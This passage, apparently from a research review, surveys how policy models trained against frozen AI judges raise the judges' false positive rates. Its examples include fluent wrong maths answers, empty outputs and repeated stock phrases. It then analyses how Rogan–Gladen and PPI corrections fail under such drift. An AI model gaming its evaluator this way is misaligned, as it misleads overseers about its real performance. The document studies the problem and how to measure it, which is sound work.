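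Wang used separate models for writing and judging. The policies were two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Eight frozen judges from four model families read a problem and a solution and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's relative confidence in "Yes", rescaled to match the true accuracy on samples from before training.

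Wang trained 12 policy-judge pairs with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, using two to four seeds per pair and no KL penalty. For each pair, Wang chose the score threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then kept it fixed. The table lists the pairs by final false positive rate (FPR).

| Judge | Policy | FPR before | FPR, steps 101–150 | Accuracy before | Accuracy, step 150 |
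|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
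| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The false positive rate (FPR) rose in all 12 pairs, by 31 to 62 percentage points. The four pairs that ended with an FPR below 80% lost at most three points of accuracy on the held-out problems, and the other eight lost between 8 and 31 points. These losses did not show up in the judges' scores. The smallest OLMo judge accepted 62% of held-out answers at the start and 100% at the end, while the accuracy of those answers fell from 33% to 2%.

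A change in the mix of problems could raise a pooled FPR by itself, as the earlier example of easy and hard tasks showed. Wang checked this on 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. With the Qwen2.5 judges, FPR rose about as much on these problems as on all problems, so a shift towards harder problems can't explain most of the overall rise.

Wang's true labels also had errors. The program that assigned them took the last number in an answer as the final answer whenever the expected format was missing, and it sometimes marked correct answers wrong. Of 300 accepted answers that the program marked wrong, 17 were correct, and 12 of those came from one pair, the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge. Correcting for this lowers that pair's final FPR from 0.54 to about 0.50.

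Accuracy on the training samples rose early on in 11 of the 12 pairs, and with the 7B judge the smaller policy went from 0.23 to a peak of 0.47. The policies were mostly just giving answers they already favored, but more often. When Wang had four of the trained policies give their single most likely answer instead of a random sample, their accuracy had hardly changed. A developer with access to true labels might therefore mistake the rise for learning.

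To check whether the training recipe was too weak to teach the policies anything, Wang repeated it with the true label as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward explains this policy's lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its failure to improve under a judge is weaker evidence against the judges, but its steep losses under some of them are not in doubt.

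### What the accepted errors look like

Many rewarded answers contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Wang's 1.5B policy had to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored the solution 0.82.

Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the judge had accepted but the program had marked wrong. Of these, 127 had a wrong plan (for example, a missing step), 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 had a misread quantity. In nearly every pair, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so extra length doesn't explain why the judge accepted them. Zhou's Qwen models also produced shorter, tidier wrong answers after self-play.

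Other policies have learned much cruder methods. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a judge that was susceptible to generic opening phrases, in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice empty answers, but a fluent solution with one wrong sum is much easier to miss, and a search for odd phrases won't find it.

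If a policy had merely found the quirks of one judge, its errors shouldn't fool a different one. Zhou had several other models score the answers from the 4B model's self-play:

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in self-play) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
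| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

All the judges accepted more wrong answers than before. Llama had the smallest increase, but its J still fell steeply because it also began to reject more of the correct answers.

Wang found less transfer between judges. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge were barely more likely than base outputs to fool a 3B Llama model. Errors from training against the 3B and 7B Qwen judges transferred more, closing 7% to 36% of the gap between the Llama model's starting false positive rate and 1. A second judge can therefore reveal part of a rise in the first judge's false positive rate, but the two studies differ on how much of the weakness judges share.

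### Could a better policy explain the rise?

A judge might miss more errors simply because the policy has become better at the task and makes subtler mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, a separate project from the self-play work, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence for this without training any models. They had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judge the solutions without an answer key.

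Stronger models' errors were harder to catch. When Qwen2.5-72B judged maths solutions, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of the wrong ones by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not come from harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution.

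How to respond to the rise depends on its cause. If the policy's growing capability were the only cause, a policy trained on perfect labels would become just as hard to judge, and protecting the judge from exploitation wouldn't help.

The accuracy figures are evidence against capability being the main cause in these experiments. Zhou's policy got no better at the test questions. None of Wang's policies gained more than four points on average at any check, and the policy with 2% accuracy had an FPR of 0.99. If only capability mattered, that policy's errors should have become easier to catch.

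As a more direct control, Zhou repeated the training with only the reward changed, from the judge's verdict to exact match with the answer key. With the judge's verdict, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. With exact match, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point. If the exact-match run started from the 4B model's error rates, the FPR can't have risen by more than about five points, so DPO by itself does not produce the large rise. But because the accuracy gain was small, it remains unclear from this control what would happen to the FPR after a long training run that made the policy much better.

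Wang's runs with true labels could in principle answer that question, but the published comparison reports accuracy, not the judges' error rates. The missing error rates matter because the policies trained with true labels also began to sample their favored answers more often. Any training of this kind may remove garbled answers that a judge rejects easily, which would raise the FPR a little regardless of the reward. Running the frozen judges on wrong answers from both kinds of policy, at similar accuracy, would separate this effect from exploitation.

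Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B in five runs that started from the same model and used the same kind of reward. In three of them, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points and the FPR rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, neither rose. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the five, so capability can't explain the difference between runs. A frozen Qwen3-4B judge also scored three of the runs. Its FPR rose from 0.35 to over 0.6 on two runs where the pass rate had risen and fell slightly on one where it had not.

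Human evaluators have the same weakness. Before this work on AI judges, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on human feedback can make a model's answers more convincing to people without making them more correct.

### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Researchers also disagree about why some judges fail sooner than others. Wang contrasts two accounts. The first, which Wang attributes to Kenton and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) among others, is that how soon a judge fails depends on the difference in capability between judge and policy, so exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The second is that it depends on the judge's own quality, regardless of the policy.

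Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang defined the capability gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Better judges usually have larger gaps, so the useful comparisons for separating the two are those where the judge with the larger gap has the lower AUC.

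Wang picked two such comparisons in advance. In the first, the 3B Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40 over the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge had a gap of 1.49 over the 1.5B policy. If the gap were decisive, the 3B judge's FPR should have risen at least as slowly as the 7B judge's. Instead, it moved halfway from its starting value to 1 in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 steps for the 7B judge. The policy trained with the 3B judge had also changed less when the FPR had moved 30% of the way. Its KL divergence from the starting policy was between 5 and 7 nats, compared with about 14 to 16 nats with the 7B judge. In the second comparison, the halfway times differed in the same direction, at 19 and 37 steps.

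These comparisons favor judge quality as the explanation, but the statistics across all 12 pairs are less conclusive. Wang calculated the rise in each FPR by steps 101–150 as a fraction of the largest rise possible from its starting value. This fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the capability gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Because the pairs were few and shared judges and policies, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

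The experiment also barely tests the case that concerned Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against 61%). It showed no sign of failing earlier than a judge of the policy's size. According to Wang, Kenton and colleagues found that weakening a judge that was already weaker than the policy made exploitation faster. Both accounts predict this, because a weaker judge has a lower AUC and is also further behind the policy.

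Parameter count is a poor substitute for either measure. Within each model family, the larger judge ended with the lower false positive rate (FPR) against the same policy. But across families, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with FPRs of 0.47, 0.76 and 0.89 against the same 0.5B policy.

### High accuracy can hide a high error rate

Several results look like exceptions to this pattern. For example, Zhou found much smaller gaps between pass rate and accuracy when the policy was usually right. When the 4B model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy on a variant of GSM8K, and after self-play the judge overstated its accuracy by less than nine points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the judge slightly understated its accuracy after self-play.

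Arithmetic accounts for much of this. The pass rate minus accuracy equals false acceptances minus false rejections, as shares of all answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. In the run with extended reasoning, that share was about 16%, which limits the gap to about 16 points. The judge's false positive rate after self-play was 0.54, so it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. Such a judge could be good enough for estimating overall accuracy, but not for filtering out individual errors.

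Zhou also tried Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and judge. It judged its own base outputs strictly, with a false positive rate of 0.13, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy grew less than it had with Qwen.

### A judge whose scores stayed below the truth

The best counterexample comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). They trained a 1.7B Qwen3 policy on competition maths problems, using a judge built on a 27B model to estimate the probability that the final answer was correct. They calibrated these probabilities on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then froze the judge.

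Over 100 training steps the policy produced 25,600 answers, and the average reward stayed four to six points below their true accuracy. The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and only 72.8% when rewards were random. Its answers grew longer, but by the same amount as with the answer key, so the extra length was probably part of learning to solve the problems.

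The gap between average reward and accuracy could stay steady even if the judge's two error rates changed, because the changes could cancel out. A second run by Agnihotri and Kapoor measured one of these rates directly. They trained the same starting policy for 50 training steps on 1,758 problems that it usually failed, with a reward that added some credit for correct steps in a solution. The judge marked 9–10% of wrong answers as correct throughout the run.

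The calibration still failed in this second run. The judge's average probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the judge on problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not hold on a set with so few correct answers. A measurement on base outputs can therefore mislead because the prompts differ, even when training has not taught the policy to exploit the judge.

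Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy against an ordinary judge built on the same 27B model, which they calibrated in the same way and read through its next-word probabilities. The average reward from this judge stayed 9 to 13 points below the truth, so it did not drift upwards either. The specially trained output layer therefore may not explain the good result in the first run. Calibration may not explain it either, because neither run separates the effect of calibration from that of using a judge about 16 times the size of the policy. The experiments also used only one seed per reward, one policy and one subject.

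### Wrong programs that gained no ground

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unit tests instead of an AI judge. The policies were small coding models that learned to write short Python programs for 250 tasks. In one set of runs, a program earned the reward by passing the task's roughly three original tests. In the other, it had to pass about 105 extra tests per task.

When the original tests determined the reward, roughly 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. With the main model, this share was 14.5% in the first quarter of the 400-step runs and 15.2% in the last, and Zhang found no significant trend. The share stayed flat in a second model family and fell slightly in a third. New 800-step runs with those two families also showed no increase, although Zhang calculated that for one of them a four-point rise would have gone undetected 63% of the time.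 On held-out tasks, the main model ended 0.2 points worse when trained with the original tests than with the extra ones (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7).

Zhang measures the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong. The FPR, which is the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept, can rise even if Zhang's measure stays constant. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 15% of accepted programs are wrong. If accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and that 15% doesn't change, the FPR rises from about 0.14 to 0.18.

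The formula from the previous section predicts this pattern for a policy that learns nothing specific about the tests. A unit test gives a program the same verdict every time, so on any one task training multiplies the probability of every passing program, right or wrong, by the same factor. The FPR rises because programs that fail the tests become rarer, but wrong programs do not become more common relative to correct ones.

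Zhang's other evidence fits this reading. Zhang compared programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of 11 tasks where wrong programs kept passing, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' programs as among the trained models'. The task with the most rewarded errors had 55 wrong programs, all different, so there was apparently no single trick for the policy to settle on. Only about half of the false positives in the main model's runs were actually wrong programs. In many of the others, the extra tests were at fault.

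Policies also fail to exploit some weaknesses of AI judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, taking between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to find biases that had less to do with the task. Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs lasted at most 100 steps, so they would have ended before a policy found the biases that took longest.

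### Essays, medical advice and larger models

Maths and code have true labels that everyone can agree on. For open-ended work, researchers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical questions in which 39% of the criteria that a weak judge newly credited were wrong at the start of training, rising to 65% by the end.

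A stronger judge showed no such trend, but the policy trained against it was hardly better. Judges who compared whole responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained one on 78% of prompts. The stronger judge had applied the rubric accurately, but the policy had learned to satisfy the rubric, which left out much of what makes a response good. A stable FPR against the rubric's criteria would not have revealed this problem.

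A judge's errors are even harder to measure in creative writing, because the "true" label often comes from another AI model. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited every judge that answered without reasoning first, regardless of the judge's size. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well even with a separate reference model, and won 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. But the reference model had also rated their outputs too highly, so measuring the training judge's FPR against it would have produced an underestimate.

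The models in this literature are also small. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Zhou's largest policy had 14 billion, and Wang's largest had 1.5 billion. The comparison of 15 models suggests that a much larger policy would probably make subtler errors even without exploiting its judge. It might also find the judge's weaknesses faster. The effect sizes in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to the effects with the largest models.

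### What the runs with rising rates had in common

These runs did not start with unusually high false positive rates (FPRs). In Wang's experiments, the 3B Qwen, 7B OLMo and 8B Llama judges all had FPRs between 0.26 and 0.29 on the 0.5B policy's outputs before training, and ended at 0.86, 0.89 and 0.76 respectively. Among Zhou's three model sizes, the 8B model started with the lowest FPR and ended with the highest.

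The judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones may better explain how much its false positive rate (FPR) rises during training. Wang's judges had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.89 before training, and those with higher AUCs generally ended with lower FPRs. Their FPRs also started lower, but they tended to move a smaller fraction of the way to 1. A high AUC seems to have limited the rise without preventing it, since the FPR of Wang's best judge still went from 0.16 to 0.47. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge had an AUC of 0.96 on the policy's answers during training, but their experiment also used different problems, a different training length and a small KL penalty, any of which might have helped.

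A judge's errors also seem to do more harm when they share a pattern that the policy can learn. A judge that favours fluent, confident solutions will make the same kind of mistake on thousands of maths problems, and a policy that learns to write that way on one problem will do so on others. The gaps in Zhang's unit tests were specific to each task, so finding one did not help the policy with the next. This would explain why persistent false positives did so little harm in that experiment, but nobody has tested the explanation by comparing an AI judge with a similarly flawed test suite on the same tasks.

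Chance also affects whether a judge's FPR rises during training. It rose in three of Zhou's five Gemma runs but not in the other two, although all five used the same starting model, judge and training method. If the probability of a rise is about three in five, a developer who trains only one policy has about a 40% chance of finding the FPR unchanged, even though the judge would fail in most runs.

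## Correcting reported accuracy with error rates from base outputs

A developer can correct a judge's acceptance rate for the judge's mistakes before reporting it as accuracy. The correction requires some responses with true labels, which show how often the judge errs and in which direction. The two standard corrections work well when there are enough labels and the labeled responses come from the policy under evaluation. But true labels are expensive, and a developer may have them only for base outputs. If training has raised the judge's FPR, as it did in Wang's and Zhou's experiments, a correction based on base-output labels can give an estimate further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected acceptance rate.

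### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. It starts from the acceptance rate of a policy with accuracy p, which is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), or more compactly FPR + J × p. Solving for p gives

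estimated accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J.

The judge from the first section had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 on base outputs, and it accepted 55% of them. The formula gives (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 0.50, which is the true accuracy. When accuracy rose to 0.60 and the error rates stayed the same, the judge accepted 62%, and the formula gives 0.60. The method's main attraction is that the developer needed no labels from the new policy to get this second estimate.

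Lee and colleagues show that a judge's raw score is too high when true accuracy is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when true accuracy is above that threshold. For this judge the threshold is 2/3, so the correction lowers acceptance rates that are below 2/3 and raises those above it.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. They estimated accuracy from 1,000 verdicts and 200 labeled responses, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 true accuracies. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals built around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

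### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average mistake directly. Count a correct response or an acceptance as 1, and a wrong response or a rejection as 0. Then

estimated accuracy = mean verdict + mean of (true label − verdict) on the labeled responses.

Among the 1,000 base outputs in the original table, each of the 100 false acceptances contributes −1 to the second term and each of the 50 false rejections contributes +1. The mean gap is (−100 + 50)/1,000 = −0.05, so the corrected accuracy is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

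Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is unbiased at any sample size if the labeled responses are a random subset of the responses being evaluated. They also prove that PPI has lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J.

A tuned version called PPI++ does better still. Its estimate is

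mean true label + λ × (mean verdict on unlabeled responses − mean verdict on labeled ones),

where λ controls how far the verdicts can move the estimate away from the labels alone. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge PPI++ just averages the labels. Rogan–Gladen divides by J instead, which magnifies the noise of a poor judge. When the TPR was 0.6 and the FPR 0.4, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

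PPI++ also gave much narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen on real data. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three competitors. With labels for 10% of the votes, under 50 per comparison, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were between 27 and 30 points wide on average. Those from Rogan–Gladen were between 76 and 96 points wide, most of the possible range.

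### What has to stay the same

Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ and Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen, mainly because they assume different sources of labels. Chen and colleagues label a random sample of the responses they want to evaluate. Lee and colleagues consider a labeled set collected in advance, whose share of correct responses may differ from that of the responses under evaluation.

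PPI is biased in that second situation even if the judge's error rates never change. With constant rates, a little algebra shows that PPI with old labels estimates

J × new accuracy + (1 − J) × old accuracy.

If accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60, PPI therefore reports 0.57. Lee and colleagues simulated a larger shift by holding the accuracy under evaluation at 0.5 and varying the labeled set's accuracy from 0.25 to 0.75, again with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The formula gives an average PPI estimate that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 across that range. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout.

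*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proves that, under constant error rates, PPI++ using another policy's labels is unbiased for a new policy only if λ = 1/J. PPI++ then becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so changing λ doesn't give a third option.

Rogan–Gladen's robustness has a condition of its own. Lee and colleagues require that the judge's behavior, given the true label, "remains invariant across the test and calibration datasets". In symbols,

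P(verdict | true label) is the same in both datasets.

This assumption is the definition of nondifferential error, with the dataset in place of the policy. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that developers commonly use the same judge and prompt for both datasets. But Wang's judges were also fixed, and their false positive rates still rose, because a judge's average error rates depend on which responses it evaluates.

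Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that response length, style or prompt type could violate the condition. Their simulation of distribution shift holds both error rates constant and varies only the share of correct responses, so it doesn't test such a case. Chen and colleagues leave changes in response style and errors that vary between items to future work. The guarantees in these two papers therefore don't cover a policy that has learned to write what the judge wrongly accepts.

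### A worked failure

Suppose that training leaves the policy's accuracy at 0.50 but raises the judge's TPR from 0.90 to 0.95 and its FPR from 0.20 to 0.60. The judge now accepts 0.475 + 0.300 = 0.775 of the responses. The developer has labels only for base outputs and applies both corrections:

- Rogan–Gladen gives (0.775 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 0.82.
- PPI gives 0.775 − 0.05 = 0.725.

The table compares this with the earlier case, in which accuracy rose and the error rates did not change.

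| | True accuracy | Share accepted | Rogan–Gladen, base rates | PPI, base labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After training, error rates unchanged | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| After training, error rates higher | 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.82 | 0.725 |

In the last row the raw score is 27.5 points too high. PPI removes only 5 of those points, and Rogan–Gladen adds almost 5 more because the raw score, 0.775, is above the crossing point of 2/3. At the base error rates, a policy with this acceptance rate would have more correct responses rejected than wrong ones accepted, so the formula adds the difference back. With accuracy at 0.50 and the TPR still at 0.9, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is further from the true accuracy than the raw score is once the FPR passes about 0.43.

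The size of the error follows from the acceptance formula. Let p be the trained policy's accuracy, and let ΔTPR and ΔFPR be the changes in the judge's rates since the developer measured them. The new acceptance rate is

(TPR + ΔTPR) × p + (FPR + ΔFPR) × (1 − p).

Subtracting the old FPR leaves J × p + ΔTPR × p + ΔFPR × (1 − p), and dividing by the old J gives

Rogan–Gladen estimate = p + [ΔTPR × p + ΔFPR × (1 − p)] / J.

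The first term is the true accuracy and the second is the error. In the example, the error is (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) / 0.7 = 0.225 / 0.7, or 32 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives an equivalent formula for the case where a developer corrects one model's score with another model's labels.

This correction is especially risky when the judge has a low J. At an accuracy of 0.50, a five-point rise in the FPR adds 2.5 points to the raw score. The same rise adds 3.6 points to the Rogan–Gladen estimate if the base J is 0.7, and 8.3 points if the base J is 0.3.

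PPI does not divide by J, so its error is the weighted change in the two rates, minus (1 − J) times any change in accuracy. Accuracy did not change in the example, so the error is just the weighted change, 22.5 points. PPI with base labels always gives base accuracy plus the judged change, while Rogan–Gladen divides the judged change by J before adding it to base accuracy. Neither method can separate the part of the judged change that comes from the policy's accuracy from the part that comes from the judge's errors.

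In Zhou's self-play run, the judge's FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.91. With a TPR near 0.96 and about 80% of the answers wrong, this implies a final acceptance rate of about 0.92. Correcting that rate using Rogan–Gladen with the base error rates would give an estimated accuracy of 0.87, and using PPI with base labels would give 0.41, when the true accuracy was about 0.20.

### Why the confidence interval looks fine

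Rogan–Gladen estimates usually come with a confidence interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the one that Lee and colleagues use rests on the variance

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p̂)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p̂² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

Here a is the acceptance rate over n verdicts, p̂ is the estimated accuracy, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the labeled sample. The first term accounts for sampling error in the responses the judge read, and the other two account for sampling error in the labeled responses used to estimate the FPR and TPR. The formula does not account for the error that arises if those rates come from a different policy.

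In the worked example, 1,000 verdicts on trained outputs and the 1,000 labeled base outputs give an estimate of 0.82, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.87. The true accuracy of 0.50 is about 13 standard errors below the estimate. More verdicts, or more labels on base outputs, would only narrow the interval around 0.82.

Resampling also can't test whether a judge's error rates hold for outputs unlike those in the labeled set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a labeled set, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a set of 65,704 pairs and computed intervals from 10,000 resamples, which varied both the papers and the judge's two error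 rates. But the labeled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper calls it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates transfer to those pairs. The resampling can't test this assumption because it always draws the error rates from the same 164 labeled pairs.

An acceptance rate depends on three unknowns (accuracy, TPR and FPR), so it can't determine accuracy by itself. For example, a rate of 0.775 fits an accuracy of 0.82 at the base error rates and 0.50 at the new ones. Verdicts alone can rule out the base rates only in an extreme case. If the judge accepts more than 90% of the trained outputs, exceeding its base TPR, Rogan–Gladen gives an accuracy above 1. The code that Lee and colleagues provide caps such estimates at 1, which can hide this warning. In Zhou's run, the acceptance rate stayed just below the TPR, so the warning would not have appeared.

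Otherwise the developer needs true labels for the trained policy's outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small sample of these labels to test whether the average gap between the true label and the corrected score is still zero.

### Comparing models with shared error rates

Developers often care more about which of two policies is better than about the accuracy of either. If they use the same TPR and FPR for every policy, Rogan–Gladen subtracts the same FPR from each score and divides by the same J. This widens the gaps between policies but can't change their order, so it can't repair a ranking that the judge got wrong.

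The policy from the worked failure has a true accuracy of 0.50. A second policy might have a true accuracy of 0.60, with the judge still accepting 90% of its correct outputs and 20% of its incorrect ones. The raw scores are 0.775 and 0.62, so the worse policy appears 15.5 points ahead. The Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates from base outputs widens that lead to 22 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a reversal like this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, several ways of estimating the gap gave very different answers:

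| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

On the labeled questions, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's. With Qwen's rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction attributed the judge's lower acceptance of Gemma's correct answers to wrong answers, and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24% when its actual accuracy was 77%. Neither model had trained against the judge. The reversal came mainly from a difference in TPR, so a developer who monitors only the FPR could miss a similar problem.

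In the paper's simulations, one model had a true lead of five points, and J was 0.3 for the other. When J for the leading model reached 0.6, Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates had a larger bias than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

Estimating the rates separately for each model removes this bias but adds noise. Lee and colleagues did this for six chatbots on Chatbot Arena and counted how often the corrected scores ranked all six correctly across 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, correction raised the number of splits with the correct ranking from 0 to 37. With GPT-4.1, correction lowered it from 86 to 46. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the data as labels instead of 10%, correction helped GPT-4.1, raising the number from 61 to 75.

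*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* encountered the same noise when comparing how often models made unsupported claims after two follow-up prompts. The gap was 11.3 points according to the automatic scorer and 7.0 according to a separate language model used as the reference. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates estimated separately for each prompt from 48 labeled responses, gave a gap of 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

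### When a wrong assumption is worse than no correction

Epidemiologists found the same problem in their own corrections. *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions* (Johnson, Flanders and colleagues, 2014) studied obesity and diabetes in 8,123 American women. The women reported their height and weight, and survey staff later measured both, so the researchers could compare self-reported obesity with measured obesity.

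Based on measurements, the odds of diabetes were 6.06 times as high for obese women as for other women. Self-reports gave a ratio of 5.53, 9% too low. Johnson and colleagues then corrected the self-reports as an investigator without the measurements would have to, using sensitivity and specificity from five published studies. None of those studies gave separate figures for women with diabetes, but self-reports identified 92% of the obese women with diabetes and 83% of those without it.

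Of the four assumptions tested about how the two groups differed, the one closest to the truth gave an odds ratio of 6.39, about 5% too high. The other three, including equal accuracy in both groups, gave odds ratios between 26% and 55% too high, which were all further off than the uncorrected figure.

Johnson and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty by drawing the sensitivity and specificity at random from a range around the assumed values. The resulting intervals still often missed the true value. In the worked example, a developer who let the TPR and FPR each vary by 0.05 around their base values would get accuracies between 0.75 and 0.89. To get an accuracy of 0.50, the developer would have to include an FPR of about 0.6 in the range, and the base data give no reason to expect one that high.

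The medical study concerns errors in an exposure and measures its results as ratios, so the size of its errors doesn't carry over to judges. But its simulations show that the opposite guess can be just as harmful, because assuming a difference between the groups when there was none also biased the results. Suppose accuracy has really risen to 0.60 and the judge's error rates are unchanged, but a developer expects the judge to have been exploited and sets its FPR to 0.4. With a TPR of 0.9 and a reported accuracy of 0.62, Rogan–Gladen would give (0.62 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.44. Assuming a higher FPR would also have been wrong for the judge in Agnihotri and Kapoor's second run, whose FPR held steady.

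### What new labels buy

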